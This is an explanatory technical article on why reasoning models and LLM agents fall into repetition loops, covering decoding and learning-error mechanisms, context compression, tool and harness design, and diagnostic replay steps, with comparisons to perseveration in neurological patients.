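$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the restatement has probability 0.30 and each candidate has $0.7/5 = 0.14$. The student has correctly learned that progress is more common than restatement, since the five candidates have a combined probability of 0.70. But greedy decoding picks the single most likely step, which is the restatement. The restatement returns the solution to the same point, where greedy decoding picks it again. This happens whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$, so with $p = 0.3$ three candidates are enough.

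Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, and they reproduced it by training a small transformer to find its way through a graph. Five paths led from a central node, and only one reached the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the central node. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% expected from picking a path at random. The looping disappeared with shorter paths, where the model could learn which one was right.

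Real models show something similar. On a problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop, then sampled 50 continuations from it and 50 from its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. This fits the theory, but the proof's assumptions remain untested in real models because nobody can list every step such a model could take.

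### Errors that return at the same point

A model can also loop even when its reasoning moves forward on each pass. When OpenThinker3-1.5B was asked to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle about five more times.

To isolate this pattern, Pipis and colleagues changed the graph task so that each training example showed a random choice among five paths, with a return to the start after a wrong choice. No path was harder to learn than another. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted, so a path that it slightly favoured on one visit tended to be favoured again on the next. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable option, so the model kept choosing the same path. On average, it entered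 its most-visited path 11.8 times, and it reached the goal in 44% of cases.

Self-reinforcement, in which the model copies its earlier choice, does not seem to explain this. The second-ranked path also stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never picks the second-ranked path, so the model had no earlier choice of it to copy.

Self-reinforcement does make existing loops worse. The researchers returned to the original task and replaced one training example in a thousand with an endless loop. These examples barely affected the model's first choices, but once it had begun to loop, the probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1. A small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to keep a model looping once it has started to repeat itself. The graph figures come from models that Pipis and colleagues retrained after a reader found an error in how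 the first versions handled padding.

### Why higher temperature hides learning errors

The usual advice for models that loop is to raise the temperature $T$. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the effect on the worked example is easy to calculate.

| Temperature | Easy restatement | The right step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
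| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

Raising the temperature makes the restatement less likely, so the loop breaks. The right step gains much less probability than the restatement loses, because the four wrong candidates gain just as much as the right step does. Even at an extremely high temperature, the right step's probability could not exceed one in six, whereas it came next 70% of the time in the training text.

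The experiments are consistent with this. Pipis and colleagues trained another version of the risk-aversion model on examples that sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, it took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72% of the time. In the task with persistent small errors, the same temperature raised accuracy to about 99% and made the walks as short as a perfect learner's. The OpenThinker students fall between these two cases, because they mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

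### What happens inside a loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks split evenly among seven kinds. Unlike AIME, LoopBench was designed to provoke loops. Three kinds of task require long arithmetic, such as division to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require a model to keep track of many dependent steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks.

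Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a repeating string of digits runs to more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, the model repeats a sentence or group of sentences. At a temperature of 0.6, a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced statement loops on 45% of the tasks. Models without reasoning training rarely produced statement loops, but they produced numerical loops about as often as reasoning models did.

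The numerical rates should be treated with some caution because the threshold is based on the claim that no task asks for more than 500 digits. One published example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that wrote it one digit per token would be counted as looping.

The statement loops are more informative. Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal state over each sentence and used the averages to sort the sentences into 200 clusters of similar meaning. The sequence of clusters began to repeat well before the wording did. During this phase, the model wrote different sentences with much the same meaning, such as "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." It also used words like "But" and "Wait" unusually often and attended unusually strongly to earlier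 instances of them. These early signs were clear enough for the researchers to build a warning system on them.

When verbatim repetition began, the entropy of the next token collapsed. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it fell close to zero in the loops. Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual change, in which probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and then become concentrated on fewer tokens. Low entropy is therefore more useful for confirming a loop than for predicting one.

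Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped attention pattern, in which the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones. This normally works well, but in a loop the recent tokens are all copies. The model therefore bases its next choice mostly on its own repetition, and the useful work earlier in the context has little influence.

LoopBench also confirms that raising the temperature does not reliably stop looping. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model looped on 92% of tasks at a temperature of 0.1 and 19% at 1.0. But for Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%, and its total loop rate barely changed. Other sampling settings changed along with the temperature, so the effect of temperature alone is uncertain.

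### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less. At a temperature of zero, the looping rate for distilled Qwen models fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) supports this finding: in failed attempts at AIME 2025, larger models returned less often to partial solutions they had already found to be wrong. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant relation between size and looping.

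Their own figures, here at a temperature of 0.6, suggest why the two groups disagree.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 19% | 37% | 56% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% | 31% |

Statement loops become less common as models get larger in both families, but in Qwen3 a rise in numerical loops cancels the improvement. Some of that rise could reflect better arithmetic, if larger models more often reach correct answers that contain long runs of zeros. AIME answers are short whole numbers, so the results of Pipis and colleagues mostly concern repeated reasoning.

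Comparisons between families also obscure the effect of size. A different distilled model with only 8 billion parameters looped on 15% of LoopBench, far less than the distilled Qwen 32B. Greater size probably reduces loops in reasoning when the training is similar, but training can matter more than size.

### Checks for each mechanism

An engineer first reads the text, because it may show that the repetition is correct, as with the zeros, or that the model had already found the answer and failed to stop. An engineer who has saved the exact context and sampling settings can then restart the model from any point in the text and see what changes.

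| Check | Result | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all but one copy of the repeated passage and restart | the loop ends | self-reinforcement was sustaining it |
| Compare the raw probability of each loop token with the top-p threshold | every token is above it | the sampler has removed the exit |
| Search the prompt and the tool outputs for the repeated passage | it occurs there more than once | copying from the context |
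| Restart just before the loop, several times, with this model and a stronger one | only the stronger model moves on | a step that this model never learned |
| Read what happens between repeats | real progress, then the same mistake | persistent errors at one decision |
| Restart at a moderately higher temperature | the loop ends and the solution has normal length | small learning errors |
| Restart at a moderately higher temperature | the loop ends but the solution is long and wandering | large learning errors |

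More than one row can apply, since a hard step may start a loop that self-reinforcement then sustains. The first two checks cover only what keeps a loop going, so the engineer still has to look for what started it.

Restarting too late can make a stronger model look as limited as the one under investigation. In the divisibility problem, the teacher recovered every time when Pipis and colleagues restarted it at the first contradiction. When they restarted it much later, after the student had repeated itself several times and fallen into a second loop, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations also got stuck. Because meaning starts to repeat before wording does, the engineer should cut the text where the ideas first recur, which may be dozens of sentences before the first exact copy.

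## Finding the cause when an agent repeats its actions

When an agent repeats an action, a tool's reply comes between one copy and the next, so the model has had a chance to notice that nothing changed. There are three places to look for the reason it didn't:

- **Missing record:** the context no longer shows that the agent made the call.
- **Unused record:** the context still shows the call, but the model makes it again anyway.
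- **Harness or tools:** a tool makes the repeat look sensible, or the code repeats the step whatever the model does.

The calls in the log can look the same in all three cases, but a better summary won't help an agent that ignores what it can already read.

### How compression removes the record

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks. The model looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history. When the harness summarised any history over a set limit, the model looped in 51.0% of runs with a limit of 8,192 tokens, 57.3% with 4,096 and 64.7% with 2,048. At the standard limit of 4,096, loops made up 24.8% of all actions, compared with 6.6% with the full history.

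Most of the other models also looped more under compression.

| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows cover only the tasks on which compression took place, because compression happens only in longer runs, which loop more anyway. Looping is 2.9 times as common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's compressed runs as in all of its full-history runs, but 1.9 times as common when we compare runs on the same tasks. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Perhaps it used so little of its older history that losing it made no difference, but we can't confirm that from the loop rates alone.

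To test whether the missing record caused the repetition, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the agent chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The 300 histories did not have the natural mix of looping and loop-free runs, but after correcting for this, the difference was still 44.3 percentage points.

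The wording of the record mattered much less than its presence. At 150 points where the agent had looped, deleting the record raised the repeat rate from 15.3% to 43.3%. The rate was 17.6% when a one-line statement of the call and its result replaced the record, and 16.5% when that statement was put inside the summary. A summary can therefore replace the original record if it mentions the call.

Some repeats after compression are reasonable. If the summary has dropped a value the agent needs, calling the tool again may be the only way to get it back. The rule in Chen and colleagues' study still counts this as a loop, because it compares each step with the whole run and not with what the agent can currently read. In 32.1% of compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Some of these repeats may have been sensible attempts to recover lost information,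 in which case the summary caused the wasted steps.

### What compression does to recent events

A summary can also reduce an event's influence on the agent even when it mentions the event. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu et al., 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through function calls. The apps keep their data, so an agent can always look up a fact it has forgotten.

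They measured how much the next action changed when they altered the context. If $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ given the full history and $q(a)$ its probability given the altered one, the total variation distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

The distance is 0 when the two contexts lead to the same choices and 1 when they lead to entirely different choices. After a correction for sampling noise, it was 0.149 when the latest events stayed in the context word for word, 0.233 when the harness merged them into the summary, and 0.289 when the researchers left them out. By this measure, summarising the latest events preserved about 40% of the benefit of keeping them verbatim.

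Min and colleagues then restored the apps to the same state at each of 590 compressions and ran the agent for up to five actions, sometimes with the recent events intact and sometimes with the new summary. With the summary, the first action hit an error about 11 more times in every 100. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only 3 in 100 at the first action, but by more at the second. This is consistent with an agent that fails first and then repeats earlier calls to work out where it was.

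Compression also made it harder for the agent to recognise that it had finished. At the last decision of a run, the agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples when it had its full history, but in 44.6% when it had a summary under the tightest limit. An agent that doesn't realise it has finished may go on to repeat completed work. Min and colleagues could not fully determine whether the summary left out information, distorted it, or included it but the agent failed to use it.

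The same team next asked whether the damage builds up gradually or comes from a few bad summaries. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 197 compressions from 82 AppWorld runs. They continued the run from each compression nine times with the summary and nine times without it, with all later compression switched off.

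Most summaries slowed the agent slightly, and few did serious harm. Continuations became longer after 151 of the 197 summaries, but only 12 added more than five steps. Only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. In runs that had originally failed, 43 of the 67 summaries made no difference to the success rate, while 27 of the 130 in successful runs lowered it. An engineer therefore can't assume that the last summary before a loop caused it, or that the summaries in a successful run were sound.

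### Repeating a call that is still in the context

Compression explains only part of the looping. Chen and colleagues reconstructed what the agent with compressed history could see at each step. In 25.2% of runs, it repeated a call that was still visible word for word. These runs made up 44% of all its looping runs, and their rate is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history. The extra loops under compression involved calls that the harness had summarised.

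Making the summary list every action taken barely reduced looping. Agents looped in 57.3% of runs with ordinary summaries, compared with 52.0% when the summary included a trace of executed calls, 54.0% when it included warnings about past actions, and 62.7% when it included a ledger of tried actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped more often with a structured trace (64.4%) than with an ordinary summary (47.1%).

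This seems to conflict with the experiment in which a single line in the summary was enough to prevent most repeats. One difference is that the researchers wrote that line and knew it was correct, while the agent's own model writes the ledger and can omit or garble an entry. Small risks also add up over a run. If the agent has a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each of 12 steps, the average length of a full-history run, the chance of at least one repeat is

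$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{12} \approx 33\%$$

This is a rough guide, because the steps are not independent and the 3.3% refers only to the latest call. But it shows how an agent can use its record well at almost every step and still loop in about a third of its runs.

Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment to test which part of the record the agent responds to. They compared 150 points where the agent had looped with 80 where calling the tool again was reasonable because an earlier call had returned something different.

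| What the context contains | Repeats where the agent had looped | Repeats where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| History before the first call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Same history, plus a note that the agent proposed the call | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Same history, plus a note of the proposal and what it would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending just after the call ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
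| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Planning an action did not make the agent less likely to choose it, which is the desired behavior because a planned action still has to be carried out. The agent almost never repeated a call immediately after it ran, but this effect weakened as more history accumulated. With the full history, the agent distinguished fairly well between pointless and useful repeats, whereas the note that only stated the result suppressed both. Qwen3-8B therefore uses its record, but less reliably as the record gets older.

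### Why looping runs fail more often

Chen and colleagues compared looping runs with other runs in six Qwen3 and Gemini models, and the looping runs failed more often in all six. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 47.6% of looping runs failed, compared with 11.7% of the others.

A loop can cause a failure by using up steps, but part of the link between looping and failure may come from task difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps, and looping becomes more likely as a run goes on. Even when Qwen3-8B had the full history, loops rose from 2.3% of its first five actions to 13.9% of actions 16 to 20. Longer runs also trigger more compression of the history, which adds more loops.

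Another result in the same paper points to task difficulty. Chen and colleagues compared the odds of failure in full-history runs with and without each kind of repetition. The odds were 1.62 times as high in runs with loops, and 2.00 times as high in runs with repeated calls that returned new information, which were not loops. Useful repeats are unlikely to cause more failures than useless ones, so both probably occur in long runs on hard tasks.

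Removing the loops is a better test of how much they reduce success. When Chen and colleagues trained models to avoid them, the success rate barely changed for Qwen3-8B but rose by about 7 percentage points for the 14B and 32B versions. This suggests that loops were mostly a symptom in the smallest model, which often couldn't solve the task anyway, but stopped the larger models from completing some tasks they could otherwise solve. The training also changed other behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loops.

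### How a history of repeats shapes the next choice

One record of a completed call makes a repeat less likely, but several identical calls in a row may make another more likely, because they form a pattern that the model can continue. A repeated sentence similarly makes another copy more likely.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models do after an agent has started repeating an action that has no effect. They ran agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B on simulated websites and searched the logs for such repeats. They took snapshots of each run at the third repeat, and also at the sixth to cover more extreme cases, then gave these to other models and asked for the next action.

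In one snapshot, an agent is looking for an order dated 19 April 2023. It clicks element 1492 three times, first to reach page 2 of the order history, then to go back to page 1, and then to return to page 2. Element 1492 does not exist, but the agent's reasons alternate as though every click had worked, so the repetition is visible only in the action. In a good response, the agent notes that the clicks have done nothing and tries a different element.

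A second model judged the responses. It counted a failure when the tested model repeated the action and showed no awareness of having done so.

| Model | Snapshots in which it continued the loop |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |

Most of these models had not produced the histories they were reading, so a model can continue a loop that another model started. This matters when a harness passes a stuck task to a stronger model along with the full log. However, Zhang and colleagues did not give the models matching histories without the repeats, so the figures measure how often models stay in a loop, but not how much the repeats contribute. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and the judge agreed with human reviewers on only about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark.

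*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a bad history can make a model perform worse. The researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Context length could not fully explain this. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering had less of it. The finding concerns errors in general, and repeating a failed call is one example.

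*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines simpler decisions, including those in noughts and crosses and bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Three of the faults the paper covers are relevant to loops. Greediness means settling too early on an option that looks good without exploring the rest. Frequency bias means tending to choose whichever action appears most often in the context, regardless of the reward it has earned. The knowing-doing gap is a failure to act on knowledge the model has. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar gap in LLM-WikiRace when they acknowledged a repeated page but still went back to it.

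If frequency bias or self-conditioning is causing the loop, removing the extra copies of the call from the history should help, even if one record remains. An engineer can test this by leaving only one copy in the context. If the loop continues, the accumulated repeats were not sustaining it.

### Noisier observations and fewer loops

If an unchanging history sustains a loop, false information might break the loop simply by making the history vary. Zenkri and Brock (2026) found evidence of this in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, which tested an agent on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose parts block one another. The lockbox had four movable joints, each with two positions. The agent had 20 steps to release the last joint, and had to work out which joints to move and in what order.

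The first experiment used a real robot controlled by OpenAI's o1, with ten trials for each kind of observation. The model solved 80% of trials whether it received camera images, images with depth, or an exact description of every joint. It reached that rate in 11 steps with plain images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of its action more often from plain images (21.7% of steps) than from the description (4.9%).

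Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. In a simulation, they gave GPT-4o reports that each had a set probability of stating the opposite of what had happened, while the lockbox itself worked normally. The model solved 23.3% of trials with accurate reports and about 66%, or 2.85 times as many, when 40% of reports were false. Performance fell again at higher rates of false reports.

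Loops, by contrast, were less common when some reports were false. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and this share was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false. Zenkri and Brock suggest that loops occur because a failed move leaves the lockbox unchanged, so the model receives the same state again, with no new information to prompt a different action.

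This explanation is plausible, but the correlation between loops and failure (−0.69) is weaker evidence than it seems, because failed trials last longer and leave more time for repeats, as with the unsolved games in LLM-WikiRace. The results from the real robot also don't fully fit the explanation. Images with depth produced the most misreadings, at 26.8%, yet the model did worse with them than with plain images. Both models are also old. Still, the simulation changed only the reports, so the false reports caused the rise in success, whatever the mechanism.

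Even accurate feedback can be poor if it is identical every time, though nobody should deliberately give a working agent false results.

### Tools and harnesses that invite repetition

A tool's name, description and replies lead the agent to expect certain behaviour. Software developers call this expected behaviour the tool's contract, and a misleading contract can make a useless call look reasonable. In the server-counting run, the search tool was named FindUnvisitedOnlineServer. An agent could easily assume that finding a server also marks it as visited, but marking it required a separate call. The reply "3,0" was correct but didn't indicate that the second call was needed. The Funnel agent had a similar problem with a query tool that showed only the first 20 rows of any result.

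A clearer reply would include the reason for the result and what would change it, such as "3,0 is still unmarked, and this search will return it until you mark it." If the agent clicks on an element that doesn't exist, the reply should be an explicit error. Otherwise the agent may assume the click worked and plan its next step from a page it never reached.

Sometimes the harness repeats a step regardless of the model's output. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such cases by analyzing an agent's code without running it. IAL-Scan maps the paths by which a result can lead back to another model or tool call, including paths that an agent framework creates implicitly. It then checks each path for an effective limit, such as a maximum number of turns. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit.

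Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 open-source agent projects with IAL-Scan, which found 74 possible unbounded loops. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, but the method detects only missing limits. It does not cover agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, as happened with Qwen3-8B in CodeGym.

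Two of the confirmed cases show how code can keep a model repeating the same failure. In LiteRAG, a planner prompts the model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and requests a plan again. The model gets no information about what was wrong, so if nothing else in the prompt changes, a model at temperature zero will give the same unusable answer. In an NVIDIA virtual assistant, the code responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again, so each failure adds another copy of that message.

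A limit would eventually stop both programs, but it would not remove the cause of the repetition. Agents in CodeGym still loop within their 30-round limit. A limit restricts how long a loop can run while the engineer looks for its cause.

### Replaying the step to find the cause

The engineer should first check the code path, because the context won't explain the repeated call if the harness makes it without the model. If the model generated the call, the engineer can reconstruct the context at that point and change one thing at a time.

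1. **Replay the step unchanged.** Sample the next action about 20 times without running it, which keeps the test safe even if the tool sends emails or deletes files. At temperature zero the samples would all be nearly identical, so use a moderate temperature, such as the 0.7 that Chen and colleagues used in some of their tests, and keep it the same throughout.
2. **Restore the record.** If the earlier call is missing from the context, put the call and its result back and sample again. A large drop in repeats points to compression.
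3. **Remove the extra copies.** If the context contains several identical calls, keep one. A drop here points to the accumulated history.
4. **Change the tool message.** Put back the original history and rewrite the latest reply so that it explains why the result is the same. A drop points to the tool.

If the true chance of a repeat is 20%, ten samples will contain no repeats 11% of the time, so a useless change could appear to work. With 20 samples, this happens only 1% of the time.

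The server-counting run shows how the steps narrow down the cause. The agent made its third search immediately after the second, and the harness always keeps the six most recent messages. The second search and its result were still in the context, so a missing record can't explain the third search. The remaining possible causes are the agent's use of its record and the wording of the reply. If the agent marks the server once the reply includes a note that it is still unmarked, the original wording was at least part of the problem. If the agent still searches again, the engineer has to examine the model.

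A changed message can also stop a loop just because it is new, as the false reports in the lockbox may have done. The engineer should try a control message of similar length that contains nothing useful. If that works just as well, the explanation in the new message wasn't what stopped the loop. The engineer should also test the new message where repeating the call is right, such as when checking on an unfinished job, because a message that stops every repeat would create a different fault.

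Finally, the engineer should let the agent continue from the repaired step. This requires restoring the files, databases or web pages to their earlier state, as Min and colleagues did with the AppWorld apps, and switching off later compression so that a new summary doesn't affect the result. The engineer should run several continuations with the repair and several without it to see whether the agent finishes the task or gets stuck somewhere else.

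## Comparing the causes with those of perseveration in patients

### Forgotten answers and unused answers

An agent may repeat itself because it has no record of what it did, or because it has a record and doesn't use it. Both causes have close counterparts in patients. The first resembles amnesia, in which a person may ask when dinner is, hear the answer, and ask again ten minutes later. The question is reasonable each time, because the person has not retained the answer.

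A patient with frontal lobe damage may repeat an action while knowing that it is wrong. In *The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan and Baddeley describe a patient who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once. When the examiner pointed out the mistake, he kept cutting and said, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

A written reminder helps to tell the two problems apart. A card showing the time of dinner gives the person with amnesia the missing fact, but it should do much less for someone who already has the fact and doesn't act on it. Luria, Pribram and Homskaya (1964) tried something similar with a 43-year-old office worker who had a left frontal tumour. They asked her to lay out draughts pieces in a row, repeating one black and two white. She repeated the instruction correctly but laid out a different row. They then put a sign in front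 of her listing the colours in order. She looked at it and still got the row wrong.

Restoring a deleted record serves the same purpose for an agent as the card. Qwen3-8B repeated a call far more often when Chen and colleagues removed the record of that call. Many loops after context compression therefore resemble amnesia. The theories of perseveration are more relevant to loops in which the agent repeats a call that it can still read.

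These labels apply to individual repetitions. Qwen3-8B produced both kinds of loop, and patients can also have both problems. Ray and Chengappa's *Perseveration in Right Hemisphere Brain Damaged Individuals* lists amnesia among the conditions in which perseveration occurs.

### Failure of executive control

The oldest explanation for the unused answer is that the brain has trouble switching between activities. Luria (1965), in *Two Kinds of Motor Perseveration in Massive Injury of the Frontal Lobes*, called this pathological inertia and noted that frontal injuries produce it mainly in movement. The term describes the problem well but doesn't explain much.

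In 1980, Donald Norman and Tim Shallice gave a more explicit account, in which most everyday actions run as learned routines. A situation triggers several routines at once, and the most strongly triggered one runs. When the situation is new or the usual routine is wrong, a supervisory system changes which one runs by strengthening one routine or suppressing another. If damage weakens this system, the strongest routine keeps running and the person perseverates. The same person becomes distractible when no routine has a strong trigger. This fits a puzzling finding from animal research, described by Luria and colleagues, that removing frontal tissue could make the same animal both repeat itself and drift away from its task.

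Their own patient could say the correct response while making the wrong movement. They asked her to raise her left hand when she heard "one" and her right hand when she heard "two". She first practised only the spoken answers, "left" and "right", and got eight in a row right. When she had to move as well, she answered "two" with "right" but raised her left hand. She could easily find a named pattern among as many as twelve pieces of paper, so a general failure to understand or remember instructions is unlikely. However, she was only one patient, and her tumour had caused swelling throughout the left side of her brain.

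Healthy people sometimes show a milder form. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) call it goal neglect, which means disregarding a requirement despite understanding and remembering it. In an earlier version of the work, Duncan and Baddeley showed people pairs of letters and numbers that changed every 0.4 seconds and asked them to read out the letters on one side of the screen. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side and a minus sign meant the left.

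Of 90 adults, 15 ignored the signs throughout the first block of 12 trials, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 could state the rule before and after the block, and labels reading PLUS and MINUS lay on the table the whole time. Five of seven patients with frontal damage also failed. Inability doesn't explain these failures, at least in the healthy participants. In a later experiment with 41 older adults, everyone who had failed began to use the signs once the experimenter pointed out each error.

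If agents fail in the same way, they should be able to report the fact they fail to use. Repetition should increase when the task has more requirements or when errors are hard to see, and decrease when someone points the errors out.

The evidence supports the first of these. The knowing-doing gap is this kind of failure, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it in LLM-WikiRace. The server-counting agent also had very weak error feedback, because "3,0" was a valid reply. The effect of adding requirements is less clear. In Duncan and Baddeley's experiment, people given a second task, responding to dots, missed an average of 6.61 dots if they heard the dot instructions last and 3.17 if they heard them first. An engineer could run the same comparison by adding unrelated instructions to an agent's prompt and changing their order.

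The timing fits less well. People who neglected the signs did so from the start, and once they had obeyed a sign, they rarely went back to ignoring them. In Qwen3-8B, however, loops made up a growing share of actions as a run went on. Part of this growth is unavoidable because later steps have more earlier steps to repeat. Even so, an agent that begins well and gets stuck after 20 steps doesn't resemble a person who never acted on the instruction.

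Such an agent may be more like the three patients in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). They had to divide 15 to 30 minutes among several fairly simple, open-ended tasks, and they typically spent too long on individual tasks. All three scored well on intelligence tests, and two did well on other tests of frontal function. Short tests with clear instructions can miss a problem that appears when a person has to manage a longer stretch of work, and the same is probably true of agents.

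### An old response and a weak new signal

Impaired executive control is a poor explanation for the patient who called a watch "a pen", because that patient was trying to follow the instruction and the wrong word came out. Many researchers now explain this recurrent type of perseveration as competition between the intended word and a recently used one. If brain damage weakens the signal for the intended word, a normal trace of the earlier word can be strong enough that the person says it instead.

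A simplified version of the contest uses the same formula as token sampling at a temperature of 1. Let $S$ be the support that a picture gives to its correct name, and let $R_k$ be what remains of a name that the patient said $k$ pictures ago. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the old name is

$$P_{\text{old}} = \frac{e^{R_k}}{e^{S}+e^{R_k}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{S-R_k}}$$

Suppose the trace starts at $R_1 = 2$ and halves with each further picture. A healthy speaker gets strong support from the picture, $S = 6$, and a patient gets only $S = 2$.

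| Pictures since the old name | Healthy speaker repeats it | Patient repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 18% |
| No trace left | 0.2% | 12% |

The trace is the same for both people, and only the strength of the new signal differs. The last row shows the ordinary rate of choosing the wrong word. In 1998, Laurent Cohen and Stanislas Dehaene found the corresponding pattern in a patient's naming errors. The chance of repeating an earlier name fell exponentially with the number of pictures in between, as expected if the old response fades normally.

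David Plaut and Tim Shallice had already built such a contest into a simulated neural network in 1993. They were modelling optic aphasia, in which people have trouble naming objects that they see. The network works as follows:

1. A picture activates a set of visual units. Long-term connections, which training has set, pass this activity on to units that represent meaning.
2. The network settles into a stable pattern of activity, which is its answer.
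3. Temporary connections then strengthen between units that were active together.
4. The next picture starts a new pattern. The long-term connections pull the network towards the right answer, while the temporary ones pull it towards the previous answer.
5. In an intact network the long-term connections win. When the researchers damage them, the previous answer wins more often.

The damaged network made both perseverations and errors of meaning, much like patients with optic aphasia. The perseverations were strongest when the damage was in or near the units that represent meaning.

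Several findings from patients support the weak-signal explanation. Buckingham and Christman (2004), in *Perseveration in Neurogenic Communication Disorders*, report that patients perseverate most on tasks that rely on the weakened ability. The patient in *Perseveration happens!* perseverated only when naming objects or pictures. In Ray and Chengappa's study of 32 people with damage to the right side of the brain, 24 perseverated when naming pictures, compared with nine in free conversation. The rates per response were much closer, at 19.3% and 15.6%, although some of the repetition counted in conversation could be ordinary emphasis.

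A more direct test is to strengthen the new signal and see whether the old word goes away. Ray and Chengappa describe a patient who perseverated when answering spoken questions but could read the right answer aloud without interference.

Martin and Dell, in *Common mechanisms underlying perseverative and nonperseverative sound and word substitutions*, extend the idea to other errors. They analysed naming errors by 94 people with aphasia to test whether a perseveration is simply a wrong word that the person happened to use recently. Their proposal fits the finding that, in slips of the tongue, healthy speakers more often say a later sound too early, while people with aphasia more often repeat an earlier one. But a fading trace can't easily explain why some words return long after the patient last said them, or why some patients with severe aphasia seem to fall back on a stock set of sounds.

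The weak-signal idea fits repeated text in language models well. On hard problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B had a weak signal for the right next step, so it produced an easy restatement instead. The lockbox results also fit, since a report that changed, even falsely, seems to have competed with the old action better than one that stayed the same.

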